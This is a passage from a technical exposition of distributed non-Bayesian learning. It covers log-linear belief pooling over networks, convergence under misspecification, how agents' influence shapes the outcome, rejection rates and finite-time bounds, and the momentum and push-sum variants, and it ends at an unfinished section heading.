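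*Learning without Recall* (2015) derives the log-linear formula by modelling an agent that applies Bayes' rule but has no memory, and so needs a new prior in every round. The paper sets that prior to the geometric average of the neighbours' beliefs, by analogy with existing log-linear rules. This derivation helps interpret the formula but does not independently support it, because it assumes the geometric average.

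### Counting the same evidence more than once

An agent with imperfect recall cannot tell new information from old information that has come back to it. With Metropolis weights on the three sensors in a line, sensor 1 puts weight 2/3 on its own belief and 1/3 on sensor 2's. Suppose the only informative observation is one made by sensor 1, worth L in log-odds. After two rounds of pooling, sensor 1 holds 5L/9, of which 4L/9 stayed with it throughout and L/9 went to sensor 2 and came back. Sensor 1 treats the returning L/9 as if it were sensor 2's own information.

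The repetition does not inflate the total, because each agent's weights sum to 1, so any weight it gives to its neighbours' log-odds reduces the weight on its own. But repetition can give some agents' data too large a share. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 1/3 to each of three neighbours. Two of them just repeat what a fourth agent told them, and the third has equally good data of its own. The fourth agent's data then get a weight of 2/3, and the third neighbour's get 1/3. Doubly stochastic weights even out such imbalances over many rounds, but not within a single round.

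The axioms alone do not require the weights to sum to 1. Molavi and colleagues note that an agent who treats its sources as independent would give each a weight of 1. Repeated exchanges can then make agents more confident without any new observations. If agent 1 starts with odds of 3 to 1 and agent 2 with even odds, both hold 3 to 1 after one exchange, 9 to 1 after two and 81 to 1 after three. With weights of 1/2, both would move to about 1.7 to 1 and stay there.

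Molavi and colleagues prove that if every agent's weights add up to the same total, and that total is above 1, all the agents can become certain of a false hypothesis, because early observations gain weight in every round. If the total is below 1, the agents stay uncertain forever, because old evidence fades. With a total of 0.9, for instance, an observation keeps only 12% of its original weight after 20 rounds. If the total is exactly 1, an agent whose neighbours all share its belief keeps that belief, a property Molavi and colleagues call unanimity.

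A full Bayesian would remove the repetition by comparing each report with earlier ones. If a neighbour's odds on a hypothesis rise from 2:1 to 6:1, and the agent knows that its own reports didn't cause the change, the new information favours the hypothesis by 3:1. Molavi and colleagues identify a class of networks in which Bayesian agents do this with a formula much like the log-linear rule. In these networks, if information from agent j can reach agent i by two routes that share no intermediary, agent i also hears from agent j directly. A Bayesian's log-odds are then a weighted sum of everything its neighbours have reported, with negative weights on some older reports to subtract what the agent has already counted.

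## Why do all the agents settle on the same hypothesis, and is it the best one?

Under the log-linear rule, repeated averaging keeps the agents' log-odds close together, while the observations move all of them in the same direction. That direction depends on the data and on each agent's influence.

Nedić and colleagues prove convergence for doubly stochastic weights in networks whose links may change between rounds. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) adapts the argument to fixed networks with unequal influence, where it is easiest to follow.

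### The proof

Take any two hypotheses θ and θ*, and let φᵢ,ₜ be agent i's log-odds of θ against θ* in round t:

φᵢ,ₜ = log( μᵢ,ₜ(θ)/μᵢ,ₜ(θ*) ).

An agent's belief in θ* is at most 1, so its belief in θ is at most e^φ. If φ falls without bound, the belief in θ goes to zero.

Let xᵢ,ₜ = log( ℓᵢ(sᵢ,ₜ|θ)/ℓᵢ(sᵢ,ₜ|θ*) ) be the evidence in agent i's observation in round t. In this notation, the log-linear rule is φᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ φⱼ,ₜ + xᵢ,ₜ₊₁. Writing the agents' log-odds and evidence as two columns of n numbers, and A for the weight matrix, turns this into

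φₜ₊₁ = Aφₜ + xₜ₊₁.

Starting from the initial log-odds φ₀, this gives φ₁ = Aφ₀ + x₁, then φ₂ = A²φ₀ + Ax₁ + x₂, and after t rounds

φₜ = Aᵗφ₀ + Σ_τ A^(t−τ) x_τ, with τ running from 1 to t.

The entry in row i and column j of Aᵏ is the weight that agent j's observation has in agent i's log-odds k rounds later. Evidence spreads through the network exactly as opinions do in DeGroot's model, so this weight converges to agent j's influence πⱼ for every agent i. For the three sensors in a line with Metropolis weights, an observation by sensor 1 has weight 0.342 at sensor 1 and 0.325 at sensor 3 after ten rounds, close to the common limit of 1/3.

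The remaining gaps shrink by a third in every round, so they add up to a finite total. If no observation can shift the log-odds by more than L, replacing all the weights by 1/3 changes the evidence in sensor 1's log-odds by at most 10L/3, whether 10 rounds have passed or a million. The same reasoning works for any matrix whose powers converge in this way, with a different constant:

φᵢ,ₜ = Σⱼ πⱼ (φⱼ,₀ + xⱼ,₁ + … + xⱼ,ₜ) + a bounded error.

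Now divide by t. The initial log-odds and the error both vanish as t grows, which leaves the average evidence per round. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws approaches their expected value. Writing dⱼ(θ) for the divergence D( fⱼ ‖ ℓⱼ(·|θ) ), the expected value of xⱼ is dⱼ(θ*) − dⱼ(θ). With probability 1, therefore,

φᵢ,ₜ/t → −Σⱼ πⱼ [ dⱼ(θ) − dⱼ(θ*) ].

The right-hand side is the same for every agent i, so they all settle on the same hypothesis. If θ* has the smallest influence-weighted sum Σⱼ πⱼ dⱼ, the limit is negative for every rival θ. Every agent's belief in each rival then goes to 0, and since there are finitely many rivals, its belief in θ* goes to 1. If all agents have equal influence, the weighted sum is F(θ)/n, so they settle on the best hypothesis.

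This argument requires observations to be independent from one round to the next, but different agents' observations within a round can be dependent. If the same gust of wind disturbs two sensors, the limit is unchanged, but F no longer measures how well a hypothesis fits the group's joint data.

If two hypotheses tie for the smallest sum, the limit is zero, and the proof does not show that the agents will favor either one. When every agent's models make identical predictions under both, all the evidence terms are zero, and the agents only average their initial log-odds. When the predictions differ but fit equally well, the log-odds wander at random.

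If agent 1 in the earlier two-agent example worked alone, it would be in this position with hypotheses 1 and 2. Each observation s shifts its log-odds by s − 1, and since the true mean is 1, the shift is equally likely to be up or down. After 100 rounds, the log-odds will typically be about 10 away from where they started. The agent will then probably be almost certain of one hypothesis, and at some later time it will be almost certain of the other.

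### What goes wrong without the conditions

The proof requires a connected network. If the network splits into separate parts, each part finds the hypothesis that best fits its own data, and these hypotheses can differ. Nedić and colleagues allow the network to change over time, as long as the links that appear within each block of B rounds (for some fixed B) together connect all the agents, and every weight in use stays above a fixed minimum.

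Another condition, that each agent keeps some weight on its own belief, makes the powers of A converge instead of cycling. This simplifies the analysis but isn't necessary on a fixed network. If two agents each adopt the other's belief in every round, agent 1's log-odds contain every second observation of its own and every second one of agent 2's. On average, each round still adds half of each agent's evidence, so both agents find the best hypothesis.

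On a changing network the condition can be essential. Suppose three agents sit in a ring. In odd rounds each adopts the belief of the agent on its left, and in even rounds that of the agent on its right, before adding its own evidence. The belief an agent passes on in one round therefore returns to it in the next. After odd rounds, agent 1's belief rests only on its own data and its left neighbour's, and after even rounds, only on its own and its right neighbour's. If these two pairs of agents have different best hypotheses, agent 1 eventually switches every round from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other, even though the network is always connected and the weights are always doubly stochastic.

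The linear rule of Jadbabaie and colleagues needs a positive self-weight aᵢᵢ because an agent with aᵢᵢ = 0 would never use its own observations.

A third condition is that the agents' initial beliefs are positive. Their values don't affect which hypothesis the agents settle on, because their effect on the log-odds is bounded while the evidence keeps growing. Suppose both agents in the two-agent example start with odds of a million to one against hypothesis 2, compared with hypothesis 3. The sums for these hypotheses are 0.25 and 0.625, so if the agents have equal influence, the log-odds shift toward hypothesis 2 by half the difference, about 0.19, per round. Overcoming the initial odds takes 74 rounds on average.

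A belief of exactly zero is different, because under geometric pooling it spreads from neighbour to neighbour. If sensor 1 at the end of the line excludes a grid point, sensor 2 also gives it zero after one round of pooling, and sensor 3 after two. In a connected network, every sensor soon excludes the point, even if the transmitter is there. Nedić and colleagues therefore require at least one best hypothesis to which every agent gives a positive initial belief. Equal initial beliefs in all hypotheses guarantee this. In the worst case, where at least one agent has excluded each hypothesis, the pooled beliefs are all zero and the agents cannot rescale them to sum to one.

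A likelihood of zero can cause the same collapse later. If an agent's model gives a faulty reading probability zero under θ, that one reading in a million can make the whole network exclude θ, even though θ explains all the other readings.

To prevent this, Nedić and colleagues assume that every observation that can occur has a probability above some fixed α > 0 under every hypothesis. A single observation can then shift the log-odds by at most log(1/α), which gives the bound L in the proof.

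### When some agents send but never listen

Information can also flow in only one direction, as when a broadcaster reaches many people and listens to none of them. Nedić and colleagues credit Salami, Ying and Sayed with extending non-Bayesian learning to such networks, which researchers call weakly connected. The log-odds recursion shows what happens in them under the log-linear rule.

If there is a single sending group, its members hold all the influence, so the receivers adopt the hypothesis that best fits the senders' data. A receiver can therefore fail to learn something it could easily have learned alone.

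Suppose the senders' data cannot distinguish A from B, and the senders hold even odds. A receiver's own observations add an average of 0.367 per round to its log-odds for A, as those of the "near" or "far" sensor did. Alone, the receiver would become certain of A. But if it gives half its weight to the senders, it halves its log-odds in every round before adding the new evidence. Its log-odds then fluctuate around 2 × 0.367 = 0.73, a belief of only about 0.68 in A.

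Receivers that listen to several sending groups have to combine conflicting messages. Suppose a receiver gives weight 0.5 to itself, 0.3 to sender X and 0.2 to sender Y, and that X's log-odds of A against B rise by 0.2 per round while Y's fall by 0.5. X has 60% of the weight that the receiver gives to others and Y has 40%, so the receiver's log-odds change by 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.08 per round. The receiver becomes certain of B, although it gives X more weight, because Y's evidence is stronger. If it had no data and pooled linearly instead, it would settle at a belief of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. Weakly connected networks can therefore produce lasting disagreement under either rule.

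### How influence decides the answer

If one hypothesis is true for every agent and every agent has some influence, the agents find that hypothesis no matter how influence is divided among them. The true hypothesis has a weighted sum of zero whatever the weights are, and global identifiability ensures that every wrong hypothesis has a positive sum. Unequal influence changes only how fast the agents learn.

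Under misspecification, influence can change the answer itself. Suppose two agents compare two hypotheses with these divergences:

| Hypothesis | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum with influence (0.5, 0.5) | Sum with influence (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

With equal influence, the agents settle on B, which is also the best hypothesis by the objective F. They settle on A instead if agent 1's influence exceeds 5/9, or about 0.56. Moderate weights can produce this imbalance. If agent 1 gives agent 2 a weight of 0.15 and agent 2 gives agent 1 a weight of 0.35, their influences are 0.7 and 0.3. Both agents then become certain of A, and nothing in their beliefs indicates that B fits the combined data better.

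The divergences already account for the quality of each agent's data, since a precise sensor produces larger log-likelihood ratios than a less precise one. Giving more influence to agents with better data would count the same advantage twice.

How often an agent gets data can also affect which hypothesis the group settles on. Nedić and colleagues let agent i miss readings at random, so that it gets one in only a fraction qᵢ of rounds. Its divergence is then multiplied by qᵢ in the sum, so a sensor that works half the time counts half as much as one that always works. This weighting makes sense if the aim is to fit all the readings the group actually gets, but it changes the objective.

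If all links work in both directions, Metropolis weights give agents equal influence. If some links are one-way, an agent that knows its own influence πᵢ can compensate by raising its likelihoods to the power 1/(nπᵢ). This multiplies its log-likelihoods by 1/(nπᵢ), which cancels πᵢ in the weighted sum. For example, an agent with twice the average influence would halve its log-likelihoods.

### A test with conflicting sensors

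Nedić and colleagues compared four rules on the search for a hidden transmitter, with 20 sensors and a grid of 100 × 100 points. Two were the log-linear rule and a faster variant that also uses information from the previous round. The other two were the linear rules, which average either before or after the Bayesian update.

They then repeated the test with 10 agents that had no data and 3 whose readings they had altered to point to the position (0, 0). Both log-linear rules still concentrated belief on the right grid point. The two linear rules did worse than before and failed to concentrate belief.

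The log-linear rules succeeded, as the theorem predicts. The altered readings from three sensors make the problem misspecified, because no grid point fits every sensor's data, but the point nearest to the transmitter still has the smallest sum of divergences. With enough misleading sensors, the minimum would move to (0, 0), and agents using the log-linear rules would settle on that point instead. The misleading sensors also shared their actual beliefs, unlike agents that set out to deceive.

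The linear rules probably fail because arithmetic averages preserve a neighbour's confident belief. If an altered sensor gives (0, 0) a belief of 0.9 and a neighbour gives that sensor a weight of 0.2, the neighbour's average for (0, 0) is at least 0.18, however strongly everyone else rejects it. The published curves follow a single agent's belief, and Nedić and colleagues report no averages over repeated runs, so the test illustrates the difference between the rules but does not measure how large or how common it is.

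### Agents that pool in different ways

Linear rules work better when one hypothesis is true for everyone. Molavi and Jadbabaie prove that, in this case, the rule of Jadbabaie and colleagues leads all agents to the truth if the problem is globally identifiable, the network is strongly connected and every agent keeps some weight on its own updated belief. Only one agent needs to start with a positive belief in the truth.

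Because log-odds do not simply add under this rule, the proof uses forecasts instead. An agent's beliefs imply a probability for each possible next observation, and earlier work had shown that these forecasts become correct. Molavi and Jadbabaie extend this result to forecasts of any finite sequence of observations.

Sequences matter because there may be no single observation that is most probable under the true hypothesis. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/3 under the true hypothesis, 1/4 under B and 3/5 under C. Heads is most probable under C, and tails under B. But the sequence heads, tails, tails is most probable under the truth, with probability 0.148, compared with 0.141 under B and 0.096 under C. The original proof did not cover cases like this one, because it required a single observation that was more probable under the truth than under any hypothesis the agent could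 distinguish from it.

In October 2026, Oukaci and colleagues proved convergence for groups in which each agent uses its own pooling rule and may change it over time, on a schedule fixed in advance. A rule qualifies if the pooled belief rises whenever a neighbour's belief rises, doubles if all the beliefs double, and does not let one neighbour's belief affect another's influence too strongly. The last condition excludes agents that follow only the most extreme opinion around them. It permits averages with any exponent ξ from −1 to 1, so agents in the same group can use harmonic, geometric and arithmetic averages at the same time.

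Each agent's neighbours have to stay the same, but the agent may gradually give them less weight. That weight must shrink more slowly than 1/t, for example as t^(−0.3). An agent that starts ignoring its neighbours too early may settle on an answer before the evidence it needs has arrived, and it also stops passing evidence on to others.

Oukaci and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a committee that has to decide whether a project is viable, too difficult technically or too expensive. Two engineers can recognise technical failure but learn nothing about cost, two economists have the opposite skills, and two managers have weak evidence on both. The engineers pool beliefs with a harmonic average, the economists with a geometric average and the managers with an arithmetic average. In some runs they all switch to the harmonic average in round 10. The average belief in the true hypothesis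 rose from 1/3 towards 1 both with and without the switch, over 300 simulations of each.

They also show that every rule of this kind is exactly equivalent to a log-linear rule whose weights depend on the current beliefs. In the earlier example, agents 1 and 2 held beliefs of 0.8 and 0.5 in A, and agent 1 pooled them arithmetically with equal weights to get 0.65. The log-odds of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.65 are 1.386, 0 and 0.619, so agent 1 would have reached the same belief using the log-linear rule with weights of about 0.45 on itself and 0.55 on agent 2. In the next round the equivalent weights would be different.

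This equivalence suggests why the theorem is hard to extend to misspecification, a problem Oukaci and colleagues leave open. If one hypothesis is true for every agent, changing weights do little harm, because the best answer is the same for any positive influences. If none is, the answer depends on the influences, which under most rules would shift with the beliefs, so the agents would have no fixed weighted sum to minimise.

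### Agents that share their models

In all these results, agents share their beliefs but not their likelihood models. People, however, also tell each other what a hypothesis means and what evidence to expect if it is true. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides add this kind of exchange to the log-linear rule. In every round, each agent replaces its models with a weighted geometric average of its own and its neighbours' models. It pools beliefs as before, possibly with different weights, and then uses its new models to interpret its next observation.

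The log-ratios of the models follow the same averaging recursion as the log-odds, but without new evidence. The agents' models therefore converge to a common model ℓ*(·|θ) for each hypothesis, a geometric average of the initial models weighted by each agent's influence in this exchange. The earlier proof then applies with ℓ* in place of the private models, and the agents settle on the hypothesis with the smallest Σᵢ πᵢ D( fᵢ ‖ ℓ*(·|θ) ).

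In the main example, two communities judge whether a vaccine is effective by the share of severe cases that occur among the vaccinated. In both communities, 70% of people are vaccinated. The observed share is 70% in community 1 and 30% in community 2. If the vaccine is effective, community 1 expects a share of 30%, while community 2 is more demanding and expects 5%. If it is not effective, they expect 70% and 80%, respectively.

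Community 2 has an influence of 0.9 when they share models, so the common models end up close to its own, at 6% and 79%. When they pool beliefs, the communities have influences of 3/8 and 5/8. The divergences are then as follows:

| Models | Hypothesis | Community 1 | Community 2 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Effective | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Private | Not effective | 0 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
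| Shared | Effective | 1.37 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Shared | Not effective | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

With private models, both communities conclude that the vaccine is effective. If they share models, both conclude that it is not, even though their data and their influence on each other's beliefs are unchanged. The conclusion reverses mostly because community 1 has adopted a demanding standard that makes its data look far worse for the vaccine. By these figures, the vaccine works in one community and not in the other, so neither conclusion is right for both.

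Sharing models can also make the whole group reject a hypothesis that is true for every agent. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides prove that this sometimes happens when each agent's model of the true hypothesis matches its own data exactly, and that sharing never helps in that case. One common model cannot match several different data distributions. For example, two sensors in different places should expect different distances to the same transmitter, so averaging their models would make both wrong.

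The argument for sharing is stronger when some agents misread their own data. Suppose 40% of severe cases in both communities are among the vaccinated, which is well below 70%, so the vaccine works. By community 2's standard, a vaccinated case is 16 times as probable if the vaccine does not work, while an unvaccinated case is only about 5 times as probable if it does. Community 2 therefore reads these data as evidence that the vaccine does not work, while community 1 reads them correctly.

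If community 2 has most of the influence on beliefs and the models stay private, both communities reach the wrong conclusion. Sharing models corrects this if community 1 has most of the influence on the models. If community 1 instead has most of the influence on beliefs and community 2 has most of the influence on the models, both communities reach the right conclusion when the models stay private, but the wrong one when they share them.

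These results depend on the strong assumption that agents revise their models only by talking to each other. Under this assumption, a community that expected 5% and kept seeing 40% would never reconsider what an effective vaccine should look like. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides acknowledge that real people might reconsider, and that this could correct some misreadings.

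## How fast do beliefs in wrong hypotheses fall, and how does the network matter?

The convergence proof split each agent's log-odds into a sum that grows in every round and an error that stays bounded. At first, the error matters, and its size depends on how quickly evidence spreads through the network. Later, the sum dominates, and beliefs in wrong hypotheses fall exponentially. The network affects the rate of this fall only through how much influence each agent has.

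### The long-run rate

Lalitha and colleagues define the rejection rate of a wrong hypothesis θ as the limit of −(1/t) log μᵢ,ₜ(θ). If there is a single best hypothesis θ*, the belief in it approaches 1, so the belief in θ falls as fast as the odds of θ against θ*. The rejection rate is then

K(θ) = Σⱼ πⱼ [ dⱼ(θ) − dⱼ(θ*) ].

Belief in a given wrong hypothesis falls at the same rate for every agent, even one that has no data. The total belief in wrong hypotheses falls at the smallest of these rates, because the hypothesis in which belief falls most slowly eventually accounts for nearly all of the total.

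In the example with two agents and normally distributed data, the sums of divergences were 2.125, 0.25 and 0.625 for hypotheses 1, 2 and 3. With equal influence, the rejection rate is (2.125 − 0.25)/2 = 0.9375 per round for hypothesis 1 and (0.625 − 0.25)/2 = 0.1875 for hypothesis 3. At these rates, the odds of hypothesis 1 against hypothesis 2 fall by a factor of 100 in about 5 rounds, and those of hypothesis 3 in about 25.

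Agent 1 alone would reject hypothesis 3 at a rate of 0.375. Averaging over the two agents halves this rate, because agent 2's data do not distinguish hypothesis 3 from hypothesis 2. A lower rate does not necessarily mean worse decisions, because averaging also reduces the noise.

The noise is large relative to the average at first. If both agents use weights of 1/2, their log-odds of hypothesis 3 against hypothesis 2 average about −4.7 after 25 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. After 100 rounds, the average is about −19 and the standard deviation is about 9. The average grows in size in proportion to t, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √t, so the rate describes a typical run well only after many rounds.

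Beliefs in wrong hypotheses fall more slowly under the linear rule of Jadbabaie and colleagues than under the log-linear rule. Lalitha and colleagues compare the two rules by their slowest rejection rate over all possible true hypotheses. An earlier upper bound on the linear rule's rate equals the log-linear rule's guaranteed rate multiplied by a constant below 1.

### Guarantees for a finite number of rounds

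A limit doesn't tell an engineer how many rounds to wait. Nedić and colleagues therefore prove a bound for the log-linear rule with doubly stochastic weights. With probability at least 1 − ρ, once t is at least N(ρ), an agent's belief in a wrong hypothesis satisfies

μᵢ,ₜ(θ) ≤ exp(−tγ₂/2 + γ₁).

The constants are

- γ₂ = (1/n) min [F(θ) − F(θ*)], where the minimum is over all hypotheses that are not best. This is the smallest rejection rate under equal influence.
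- γ₁ = 12 log n · log(1/α)/(1 − λ), plus the largest initial log-odds of a wrong hypothesis against a best one. The second part is zero if all initial beliefs are equal.
- N(ρ) = 8 (log α)² log(1/ρ)/γ₂², rounded up.

Here α is the smallest probability that any model gives to an observation that can occur, and λ, which is below 1, measures how quickly averaging evens out differences. After k rounds, the weight of an observation at any agent differs from 1/n by at most √2 λᵏ. If the network changes, λ = (1 − η/(4n²))^(1/B), where η is the smallest positive weight and B is the number of rounds within which the links together connect all the agents.

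The proof first shows that the expected log-odds are at most γ₁ − tγ₂. It then uses McDiarmid's inequality, which makes it unlikely that a function of many independent observations strays far from its average if no single observation changes it much. Half of the expected fall, tγ₂/2, is set aside to allow for unlucky observations, so the bound falls at only half the true rate.

Suppose γ₂ = 0.1, α = 0.1 and the failure probability ρ is 0.05. Then N(ρ) = 8 × 5.30 × 3.00/0.01, so the bound applies only after about 12,700 rounds. For three sensors in a line, with the weights that Nedić and colleagues recommend, 1/(1 − λ) is 6 and γ₁ is about 182. When the bound first applies, it limits the belief in a wrong hypothesis to about 10⁻¹⁹⁷, which is far smaller than any application needs. The sensors would have become sure enough to act thousands of rounds earlier, but the theorem gives no guarantee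 for those rounds.

Two steps in the proof cause most of this looseness. One allows for every observation moving the log-odds by the maximum of log 10 = 2.3 in either direction, although typical observations move them much less when γ₂ is only 0.1. The other does not account for independent noise cancelling between agents. For comparison, if one hypothesis were true and a lone agent had normally distributed data with the same rejection rate of 0.1, then after about 220 rounds there would be a 95% chance that its log-odds had fallen at least half as far as expected. Twenty such agents would need about 11 rounds once their evidence had mixed.

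As worded, the theorem covers all rounds after N(ρ) and all wrong hypotheses at once, which is more than its proof establishes. The proof bounds the failure probability for only one round and one hypothesis at a time. Covering all later rounds by adding up their failure probabilities raises the wait in the example from 12,700 to about 48,000 rounds, even for a single agent and a single wrong hypothesis.

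Shahrampour, Rakhlin and Jadbabaie (2014), in *Distributed Detection*, independently derived a similar bound for fixed networks. For equal initial beliefs and a step size of 1, it reads

log(1 − μᵢ,ₜ(θ*)) ≤ −Kt + √(2b²t log(m/ρ)) + 8b log n/(1 − λ) + log m.

K is the smallest rejection rate, b is the largest absolute value of any log-likelihood, and λ is now the second-largest absolute value among the weight matrix's eigenvalues. The difference 1 − λ is the spectral gap. The first term falls at the full rate, the second allows for noise, and the third is the network's contribution to the start-up period.

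With the same numbers for the three sensors and two hypotheses, this bound becomes informative after about 6,100 rounds. It is still very cautious because it also assumes worst-case observations. Unlike Nedić and colleagues, Shahrampour and colleagues allow one-way links and unequal influence, but they require a hypothesis that is true for every agent.

### How the shape of the network sets the start-up period

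The shape of the network affects both bounds through log n/(1 − λ). Nedić and colleagues use lazy Metropolis weights, which halve the Metropolis weight an agent gives each neighbour and add the other half to the agent's weight on itself. With these weights, 1/(1 − λ) grows at most in proportion to n², so γ₁ grows at most in proportion to n² log n.

A line of agents shows where the n² comes from. In every round, each agent between the two ends passes equal shares of its evidence to the left and right. The evidence therefore diffuses, taking roughly k² rounds to travel k links. For a line of n agents with lazy Metropolis weights, the spectral gap is (1 − cos(π/n))/3, or about 1.6/n². Its inverse is about 61 for 10 agents and 6,080 for 100.

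The factor log n comes from adding up the errors in the agents' weights. After k rounds, the weights on an observation can differ from their limits by a total of up to about nλᵏ. This bound is useless until k reaches about (log n)/(1 − λ), so the proof has to allow for badly unequal weights until then.

Shahrampour and colleagues calculate the start-up period for three network shapes. Ignoring logarithms, it is constant on a star, where all agents communicate through one centre, grows like n on a square grid whose opposite edges are joined, and grows like n² on a cycle. They describe these times as proportional to the network's diameter, the most links needed to get from one agent to another. But on the grid and the cycle, the times grow with the square of the diameter, as we would expect from the ink comparison.

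The star's advantage depends on unequal influence. In the paper's version, the outer agents all listen to the centre, which therefore has half of the total influence however many agents there are. With ordinary Metropolis weights, all agents have the same influence, but each outer agent gives the centre a weight of only 1/n. The spectral gap therefore falls to 1/n, and the start-up period grows with n.

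Removing links tends to slow learning. Suppose three sensors are all linked and use weights of 1/3. One round of averaging then gives them identical log-odds, apart from new evidence. If the link between sensors 1 and 3 fails and each adds the weight it gave the other to the weight it gives itself, the result is the Metropolis matrix for three sensors in a line. Differences between the sensors' log-odds now shrink by only a third per round. Shahrampour and colleagues prove that, for symmetric weight matrices with no negative eigenvalues, removing a link in this way never widens the spectral gap.

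They also simulated 50 agents and removed 50 two-way links at random, one at a time. At each stage they measured how far four agents' beliefs deviated, over 300 rounds, from those of an expert who received every observation directly. This deviation grew almost steadily as links were removed. It did not grow at every step, because a narrower gap raises the upper bound on the deviation but not necessarily the deviation itself.

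Agents can sometimes widen the gap without new links by changing how much weight they give their own beliefs. Suppose two agents each give the other's belief a weight of 0.9. They nearly swap beliefs in every round, so the difference between their beliefs changes sign and shrinks by only 20%. If they raise their self-weights from 0.1 to 0.5, the difference disappears in one round. Shahrampour and colleagues give a formula for the best such adjustment, which leaves each agent's influence unchanged. The adjustment helps only when this swapping is the main obstacle. On a line with Metropolis weights, extra self-weight slows the spread of evidence.

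### A faster rule with one step of memory

On a line of n agents, news from one end needs at least n − 1 rounds to reach the other. Ordinary averaging takes about n² because evidence keeps moving back and forth. Nedić and colleagues reduce this to about n with a rule that also uses beliefs from the previous round:

μᵢ,ₜ₊₁(θ) ∝ ℓᵢ(sᵢ,ₜ₊₁|θ) · Πⱼ μⱼ,ₜ(θ)^((1+σ)aᵢⱼ) / Πⱼ [μⱼ,ₜ₋₁(θ) ℓⱼ(sⱼ,ₜ|θ)]^(σaᵢⱼ).

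In log-odds, the rule is easier to read:

φᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ [ φⱼ,ₜ + σ(φⱼ,ₜ − φⱼ,ₜ₋₁ − xⱼ,ₜ) ] + xᵢ,ₜ₊₁.

The expression in round brackets is the change in agent j's log-odds in the last round, minus the evidence that agent j observed itself, which leaves the change due to averaging. The rule adds most of this change again before the next average, on the assumption that it will continue in the same direction. Engineers call this momentum, and it keeps evidence moving through the network instead of wandering. Each agent can calculate the adjusted log-beliefs and send those, so the messages need not become longer.

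The agents set σ = 1 − 2/(9U + 1), where U is an upper bound on the number of agents. With U = 20, σ is about 0.989. The guarantee has the same form as before, but with γ₁ = 72 U log n · log(1/α). If U is a fixed multiple of n, γ₁ grows like n log n. The table compares γ₁ for the two rules on a line, with U = n, α = 0.1 and equal initial beliefs.

| Agents in the line | γ₁, ordinary log-linear rule | γ₁, rule with memory |
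|---|---|---|
| 3 | 180 | 550 |
| 10 | 3,900 | 3,800 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 9,900 |
| 100 | 770,000 | 76,000 |

By this measure, the rule with memory helps only on lines of more than about 10 agents. Its guarantee also takes effect later, because N(ρ) is six times as large. In the earlier example, the number of rounds before it applies rises from 12,700 to about 76,000. These figures compare the rules' guarantees, and their actual speeds may differ.

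The rule also has stricter network requirements. The links must be fixed and work in both directions, and every agent must know U, the upper bound on n. An engineer who installs 100 sensors can easily supply U. In a network that agents join and leave freely, the bound may have to be so loose that most of the gain disappears. If U were as large as n², γ₁ would again grow like n² log n.

Nedić and colleagues tested how learning time grows with the number of agents on paths, circles and grids. They compared the linear rule of Jadbabaie and colleagues, the log-linear rule and the rule with memory. Only one agent had data that could distinguish between the hypotheses. They measured learning time as the number of rounds until every agent's belief in each wrong hypothesis was below 0.01, averaged over 50 runs. On a path, learning time grew rapidly with the number of agents. Circles and grids, which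 are better connected, needed fewer rounds.

Slow mixing only partly explains this growth. If one agent has all the information and everyone has equal influence, the rejection rate is that agent's divergence divided by the number of agents, n, so doubling n halves the long-run rate even if evidence spreads instantly. Larger networks in this test therefore have both a longer start-up period and a slower fall in beliefs afterwards. The slowdown would be smaller if every agent had useful data.

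### Equal influence over changing one-way links

Metropolis weights require two-way links. With one-way links, ordinary averaging usually gives agents unequal influence. Suppose agent 1 sends to agents 2 and 3, agent 2 sends to agent 3, and agent 3 sends to agent 1. If each agent gives equal weight to itself and everyone it hears from, their influences are 4/9, 2/9 and 3/9. An agent that knew its own influence could correct for this by rescaling its likelihoods, but on a changing network that influence may not be fixed.

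The tutorial by Nedić and colleagues describes a rule based on push-sum, a method for computing averages over one-way links. Each agent keeps one additional number yᵢ, which starts at 1. In every round, agent j divides yⱼ into equal shares for all dⱼ agents that receive its message, counting itself. Each agent adds up the shares it receives, then updates its belief:

yᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = Σⱼ yⱼ,ₜ/dⱼ,

μᵢ,ₜ₊₁(θ) ∝ [ ℓᵢ(sᵢ,ₜ₊₁|θ) · Πⱼ μⱼ,ₜ(θ)^(yⱼ,ₜ/dⱼ) ]^(1/yᵢ,ₜ₊₁).

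The sum and the product run over agent i and the agents it hears from. The rule becomes clearer if we multiply each agent's log-odds by its y and call the result z. Then

zᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = Σⱼ zⱼ,ₜ/dⱼ + xᵢ,ₜ₊₁.

So z moves through the network in the same shares as y, and each agent adds its new evidence in full. Sharing never changes the network's total of z, because each agent's shares add up to the z it had. Some agents receive more z than others, but they also receive more y, so dividing z by y to recover the log-odds cancels the imbalance.

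In the three-agent network, the y values settle at 1, 2/3 and 4/3. Suppose agent 1 then makes an observation worth L in log-odds. As the agents pass shares of it around, its contribution to z approaches L/3 at agent 1, 2L/9 at agent 2 and 4L/9 at agent 3. Dividing each contribution by that agent's y value gives L/3, so the observation has a weight of 1/3 at every agent. The same holds for observations by agents 2 and 3.

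To use the rule, an agent must know how many others receive its messages. This number is easy to find over wired connections but harder for a radio transmitter whose listeners don't reply.

The finite-time guarantee keeps the term tγ₂/2 but divides γ₁ by a constant δ and the main term of N(ρ) by δ². The constant δ reflects how small the y values can become. In the three-agent example, y never falls below about 0.66. For general networks, the tutorial's only guarantee is that δ is at least 1/n^(nB). With 10 agents and a network that is strongly connected in every round, this bound is 10⁻¹⁰, which could multiply the wait by 10²⁰, so the worst-case guarantee has no practical value. If every agent has the same number of links in every round, δ is 1 and the penalty disappears, although the general bound on 1/(1 − λ) still grows like n³.

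### Data without a bound

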